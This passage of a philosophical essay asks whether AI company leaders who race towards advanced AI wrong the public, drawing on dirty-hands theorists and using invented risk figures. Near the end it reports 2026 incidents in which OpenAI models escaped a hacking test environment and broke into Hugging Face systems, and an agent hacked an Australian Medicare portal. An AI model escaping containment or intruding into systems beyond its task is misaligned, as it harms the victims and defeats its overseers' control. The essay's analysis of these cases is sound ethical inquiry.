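Racing can also make other companies hurry. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that the company did not discuss the strong incentives to accelerate that it would face, or how its actions would affect other laboratories. According to thezvi, Anthropic induces others both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are, this is a bad trade-off. Amodei himself says that a company can have some influence on others without leading, which weakens the case for leading.

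Racing has to be better than every alternative, not just dropping out. For example, a company could continue while offering to stop if its rivals did. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Altman endorsed the idea, and that the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections could renew efforts to regulate AI. It is harder to argue that American rivals will never stop when their leaders are asking for common limits, though this affects the argument about China less.

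The blogger thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. The answer would help to identify his justification. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first depends on rivals. A leader who would refuse a pause that bound everyone is exposing the public to a risk partly for the sake of the benefits, and she needs a different defence from that of a leader who chooses the lesser of two evils that other people have forced on her.

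The case for racing may also be stronger in some years than in others. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, someone could have been justified in moving quickly in 2023 but not today.

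There is reasonable evidence that a careful company can do some good at the front of AI development. There is much less evidence that this good outweighs the effect of making everyone else go faster, and the justification for racing depends on that comparison. An AI leader who calls racing the least-bad option may be right, but nobody has shown that she is.

### When every rival has the same defence

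When one company races, it gives the others a reason to race. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, could build dangerous AI, and both leaders care only about lowering the total chance of catastrophe. The figures are again invented.

| | Birch stays out | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stays out | 1% | 10% |
| Alder races | 9% | 8% |

Two racers are slightly safer than one here, perhaps because each restrains the other. Brockman suggested something like this in 2016, when he wrote that many agents with similar capabilities could restrain a bad one.

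If Birch is racing, Alder lowers the risk from 10% to 8% by joining. If Alder is racing, Birch lowers it from 9% to 8%. So each leader is right that dropping out alone would make things worse, and according to step 1 of the objection, neither does wrong by racing. Yet the public faces an 8% risk when it could have faced 1%.

Each leader is justified in racing only while the other keeps racing. If Birch offers to stop and lets Alder verify that it has, Alder can no longer justify continuing, because the risk would be 9% if Alder raced alone and 1% if both stopped. A leader who is right to race may therefore still be wrong to pass up an easy chance for both to stop, whether or not she accepts Marcus's duty to prevent conflicts.

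Companies cannot always make such agreements on their own. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That may excuse a leader who tries to reach an agreement and fails, but not one who never tries.

The rivals' defences can also contradict each other. If Alder and Birch each say the other company is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, even if both are right that quitting would raise the risk. If the leaders of four companies each believe their own is the safest, at least three are mistaken. A leader who knows that her rivals see her as she sees them should be less sure of her own judgement and want someone outside the company to check it.

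### When the leader helped to start the race

Suppose that when a leader founded her company, her rivals were moving slowly and the chance of catastrophe was 6%, but her arrival made them hurry. If she quit now, they would keep hurrying and the risk would be 10%, compared with 8% if she continues. She is right to continue, and right to say that quitting would make things worse. But she raised the risk from 6% to 8% by founding the company.

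Amodei says that the aim was to reduce the overall risk compared with what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This is a harder test than comparing continuing with quitting, which leaves out the risk a company has already added. To pass the test, Anthropic must have reduced the risk through safer practices by more than it increased the risk by accelerating the field.

If it fails the test, a critic who denies that moral dilemmas exist can still look for an earlier wrong, with or without Donagan's exception. But if founding the company was also justified, the leader helped make racing necessary without doing wrong, and the critic has to look further back or give up the search.

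In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup". The warning was about openness rather than racing, and the founders did consider it, though a critic may think so serious a question deserved a longer discussion.

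They also had early evidence that a new rival would intensify the competition. On the day they announced OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he suggested raising everyone's pay. Musk now runs a company that competes with both. Each founder may have had a good reason to enter, given the existing companies, but each new company also gave later founders another rival to worry about.

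*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. This is one critic's account, and giving an impression is less than making a promise. But if the leaders did give such an assurance, the people who joined or invested because of it may have a complaint of the kind Ross recognised. Anthropic might answer that circumstances changed and that breaking the assurance was justified, but Ross would reply that the company should still make it up to those people.

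## What a leader who races would owe on each view

Suppose that the leader in the invented example is right to race. Racing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and 5 of those 8 points come from her own systems. Her hurried test has also damaged the hospital's records, which will cost £1 million to restore. Ross, Hare and the others were not writing about AI companies, so what each would tell her must be inferred from what they wrote about broken promises, torture and stolen steaks.

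Whichever view is right, the leader has to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk from her own systems, even if she owes nobody anything for the risk that is left. If she finds a way to cut that risk from 5 points to 4 without helping her rivals, carrying on as before is no longer the least-bad option, and it would be wrong in the ordinary way.

### If she has done no wrong

An act-consequentialist would say that the leader has done no wrong and has nothing to feel guilty about, but that she must still do whatever will have the best results next, regardless of whose systems the remaining risk comes from. Suppose she can either make her own systems safer or give a rival a safety technique, and each would cut the total risk by one point. To an act-consequentialist, the two options would be equally good. Someone who thinks that the leader has to answer for her own 5 points of risk would expect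 her to make her own systems safer first.

The hospital's patients may do badly under this theory. Suppose another £1 million of safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the work saves 8,000 lives on average, and restoring the records would do much less good. The leader might still pay for the records, but her reason would be that hospitals will stop cooperating with companies that don't pay for damage, not that the patients suffered a loss.

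Nielsen can avoid this result by accepting a separate duty to pay for the records and telling the leader to meet it first.

Hare would want her to feel some guilt, but the right amount is hard to judge. If she feels too little, she may stop checking whether racing is still necessary. If she feels too much, she may quit to ease her conscience, which would raise the risk from 8% to 10%. He would also expect her to follow the general rule that people pay for what they damage.

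### If she has wronged someone

For Stocker, the 5 points of risk remain a bad feature of racing after the leader has rightly decided to race, but this doesn't identify anyone she has wronged. Nick (2021), in *Dirty Hands and Moral Conflict*, quotes Stocker's remark that dirty hands "do not simply involve mere bads and harms" but betray or violate people, principles or values. So the leader has dirty hands only if racing betrays or violates one of these.

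Nick's own test is whether the agent seriously violates or betrays a core moral value. She contrasts a politician who orders torture with someone who misses coffee with a friend to help after a road accident. In the second case, regret would be enough, and anguish and a sense of pollution would be out of place. The damaged records, if the leader restores them, seem closer to the missed coffee. Risking the lives of people who never agreed to it is a better candidate for dirty hands, though Nick accepts that the threshold is vague. The leader may therefore have more reason for anguish about the risk than about the records, although it is easier to say what she owes for the records.

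Gowans would say that she has failed the patients, and perhaps everyone else, without necessarily being to blame. Because he thinks each person has a unique value, he would also have reason to want her to find out what each patient lost. One patient may have lost the only record of a dangerous allergy, while another just has to fill in some forms again. Sending both the same cheque and letter would not be an adequate response.

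Thomson and Eggert give the patients the clearest claim. If they had a right that the leader not damage their records, she infringed it and should compensate them, even though the test was for everyone's benefit. Eggert would add that the leader may owe an apology and that remorse would be appropriate. Spafford would agree about the apology but might spread the cost among everyone whose risk has fallen, at about an eightieth of a penny each.

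Thomson's view is less clear about the risk. The leader may claim to be like the trolley driver, who in Thomson's view owes no compensation. But the driver only redirects an existing danger, while the leader slows her rivals and also creates a new danger of her own.

| View | Has she done wrong? | Fitting feeling | Who can complain? | Apology | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism | No | Regret | Nobody, if she does what is best next | Only if it does good | Wherever the money does most good |
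| Nielsen | No | Regret, though guilty feelings are natural | The patients, if he adds a duty to pay and she doesn't | Not for a wrong | He can require her to pay for the records |
| Hare | No | Guilt, in a useful amount | Nobody, if she did what was best | As a good habit | As a good general rule |
| Stocker | Yes, if racing violates or betrays someone | Distress at what she did | Whoever she violated or betrayed | Fits if she betrayed someone | Left open |
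| Gowans | Yes, to those she failed | Guilt, without blame | The patients, and perhaps the public | Fits | Fits, and should suit each person |
| Thomson and Eggert | Yes, to those whose rights she infringed | Remorse, for Eggert | The patients, and the public if they have a right against the risk | May be owed | Pay for the records |

### A risk that comes to nothing

Suppose a decade passes without a catastrophe. The patients can still complain of their loss, but it is less obvious what anyone else could complain about.

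A person can wrong someone by putting her at risk, even if she is never hurt. If a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, he wrongs her even if the gun only clicks and she never finds out. Philosophers disagree about why. John Oberdiek, the specificationist about rights, writes about "pure risk", meaning risk considered apart from any harm that follows, and his book *Imposing risk* (2017) has a chapter on a right against risking.

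According to a 2013 review on Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Oberdiek argues that a risk that never turns into harm may not affect the victim's "experiential or biological life" but may affect her "normative life", because it leaves her with fewer options. Someone who lays traps on a hillside limits where a walker can safely go, even if the walker never steps on one.

The reviewer still objected that risk "limits" options only metaphorically, since the victim sometimes has as many choices as before. The sleeping neighbour, for instance, can do everything the next morning that she could have done if the man had left his gun at home.

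The argument is even harder to apply to the AI leader. If she had stayed out, everyone would have faced a 10% risk, so if risk takes options away from people, she has restored some. Oberdiek could reply that she must answer for the 5 percentage points she added, even though she removed 7 from her rivals' total. But if he is right that justifiable conduct is not opposed to any right, then a justifiable risk doesn't infringe one either, and even a philosopher who believes in a right against risking may conclude that she infringed no right.

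Some people lose sleep worrying about AI, and that is a real harm. But fear doesn't seem to explain how pure risk could wrong people. If it did, the leader could avoid wronging anyone by keeping the danger secret, and secrecy seems to make her conduct worse.

A better explanation is that the leader made a decision that was not hers alone to make. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying untreated and an 8% chance if a surgeon operates, with 5 of those 8 points coming from the operation itself. If the patient is unconscious and nobody can be reached to decide for her, the surgeon may operate. If she is awake, he has to ask, and if he operates without asking, he wrongs her even though he has improved her chances.

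Members of the public are able to consent or refuse, but the leader can't ask all 8 billion of them, and some would refuse while others agreed. Governments, though, often decide which risks people may impose on one another, and she could give governments her figures and let them stop her. On this account, she owes the public information and a say in the decision, rather than money, for a risk that comes to nothing.

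If the leader could have raced and still told the public what she was doing, her justification for racing does not justify keeping quiet. The consistency objection covers only what she had to do, so the public could complain about her silence even if a justified act is never wrong.

### Responsibilities to billions of strangers

De Wijze reads Gowans as recognising universal duties to all persons, so Gowans's analogy from family and friends to strangers may extend to all 8 billion people, even though the leader will never hear of most of them. These universal duties can clash with the duties of particular roles, and the leader has such a role, since her staff and investors also expect things of her.

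The number of people is not a problem in itself. Anyone who refrains from poisoning a river meets that responsibility to everyone downstream, whether there are ten of them or ten million, though feeding them all would be much harder. A responsibility not to endanger strangers also only requires refraining from harm, and nearly everyone meets it towards billions of people every day without trying.

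Small risks are more of a problem. We subject others to risk all the time and they do the same to us, as noted in the publisher's description of *Imposing risk*. A woman who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on her route. If each of them could complain, she might wrong a thousand people in one drive.

Gowans can say that the pedestrians have no complaint against the driver because the risk is tiny and because most of them impose similar risks on others by driving or taking buses. Neither reason applies to the AI leader, since a 5% chance of catastrophe is not tiny and the public does not impose a comparable risk on her. So Gowans can excuse the driver without excusing the leader, though he would still have to say how large a risk must be before imposing it on someone fails that person.

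Gowans's view is harder to apply to the leader who stays out. If she has a responsibility to protect strangers as well as a responsibility not to endanger them, she fails 8 billion people by leaving them with a 10% risk. Gowans could accept this as unavoidable wrongdoing. But it would be absurd to say that a talented engineer fails everyone on earth by becoming a music teacher when he could have founded a careful AI company and lowered the risk by 2 points.

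Gowans can avoid saying so only by treating the responsibility not to create dangers as stricter than the responsibility to prevent them. Many people already think it is, and it would explain why the leader owes the public more for the 5 points of risk she creates than for the 3 her rivals create. An act-consequentialist would reject the distinction, because on that view a point of risk is equally bad whoever adds it.

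### When nobody is left to repay

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate or apologise to. Even a smaller catastrophe could make compensation impossible. If one person in ten died, and the company owed their families £1 million for each death, the bill would be £800 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year.

Someone who believes that "ought implies can" might conclude that the leader owes nothing in these cases, because she could not make amends. But then she would owe less for a worse catastrophe. A company would owe something for damaging a hospital's records but nothing for wiping out a country. Tessman would say that the requirement remains even though nobody can meet it. That avoids the absurd result but gives the leader nothing to do.

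A more useful answer is that she must do beforehand what she will be unable to do afterwards. A man who knows he may not return from an expedition arranges for someone to look after his children before he leaves, since it would be foolish to promise to make it up to them later. A leader who says her company will take responsibility if something goes badly wrong is offering very little, because the people harmed may be dead.

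She can give the people she puts at risk little in advance. Insurance is worthless if nobody survives to claim it. But she can pay for safety research, share what she has learned with her rivals, and allow outsiders to inspect her systems and order her to stop. If racing makes her company rich, she can share some of the money with the people who bore the risk while they are still alive.

Most of these are precautions rather than repair, and an act-consequentialist would recommend them because they reduce the risk. So when we consider the worst outcomes, it matters less whether a justified act can also be wrong. Sharing the money is an exception. Someone who accepts Thomson's view of rights could say that the public is owed something for having borne the risk. An act-consequentialist would give the money to whoever could use it best, which might be a small group of very poor people. The public's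 claim is uncertain in any case, because each member of the public also gained from the 2-point fall in risk.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in 2026 show who might have a complaint when an AI company harms someone in particular. Both were failures, so they do not show that a justified act can be wrong.

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the models ran code on 41 of the systems that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

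In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message went unnoticed until the following afternoon. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information.

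If that is right, individual patients have less to complain about than those in the invented example, who lost their records. Services Australia has a complaint about the intrusion, since its portal was not open to anyone who could find a way in, and about waiting at least 29 days to hear of it.

Nobody at OpenAI chose either intrusion as the lesser evil. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company disabled its usual safeguards for the July test to see how far the models could go, but meant to keep the models in an isolated area. A team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet, and the company later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Even if testing the models was justified, letting them escape was not, so the consistency objection does not apply.

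OpenAI's first public response to the July incident was restrained. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Confirms 'Significant Security Incident' as Model Hacked Hugging Face*, Altman acknowledged the incident and thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this", but did not apologize.

OpenAI said more to Australia. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported on 29 September that the company had apologised for the incident and its response. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that it also promised an Australian task force to ward off future attacks. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney by apologising. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*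 (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that the company would notify people immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

Kwon spoke of rebuilding trust with "the Australian people", so a company can at least address an apology to millions of strangers. Whether they accept it is a separate question, because no single person can accept it for all of them.

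Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. He wanted these rather than damages, and TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he was not suing. The computing power was to help the Hugging Face community strengthen its cyber defences, and the records were for independent researchers to study (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The cost of the damage is therefore only a rough guide to what a victim may want. The hospital's patients might also care more about learning exactly what happened than about a payment.

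OpenAI could apologise and promise to do better because it should have done better. A leader who was right to run the hurried test can't honestly promise never to run another, since she would do the same in the same situation. She can promise to try to avoid that situation in future, as Eggert recommends, for instance by seeking an agreement with her rivals that would give everyone time to test properly.

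### Moral cover and reluctance

A leader's beliefs about justified wrongs may also affect how she behaves. De Wijze mentions the danger that talk of dirty hands will serve as moral cover, and a related slippery slope in which false claims to have dirty hands far too easily replace the rare genuine cases. He takes the slippery slope seriously but leaves it for another occasion. Williams had the opposite fear, that leaders without reluctance will act too readily.

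Both are predictions about behaviour, and neither philosopher supports his with a study. Researchers could run one by asking managers at software companies to approve or reject a series of hurried tests, some necessary and some not. Half the managers would first read an argument that a justified act can still wrong people, and the other half would read an argument that it can't. The first group should approve more of the unnecessary tests if the worry about moral cover is correct, and fewer if Williams is right.

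Such a study would be limited because the managers would have nothing at stake, and reading one argument may not change how reluctant anyone is. But what real leaders say is even weaker evidence, since a leader can work out what to say after she has decided.

Both effects could occur in the same person. Her reluctance may make her look harder for another option before she races. Once she has raced, admitting that her hands are dirty may make her feel that she has settled the matter, so she never pays for the records.

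Eggert says that accepting dirty hands does not give anyone "a carte blanche" to override moral constraints. She calls it an emergency measure and cites Isaiah Berlin's view that such measures must be exceptional and necessary to preserve a system that exists to make them unnecessary. That standard is hard to meet for a company that has been racing for years and plans to continue. If its leader calls every new model an emergency, we have reason to doubt that she is using the idea honestly.

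A dishonest leader may not need the idea of dirty hands, since she can use the consistency objection as an excuse too. If she admits that she has wronged the patients, they can ask her for £1 million and an explanation, so the admission protects her only if nobody holds her to it. Talk of justified wrongdoing is therefore probably less dangerous where victims can make a company pay, though someone would have to test this prediction too.
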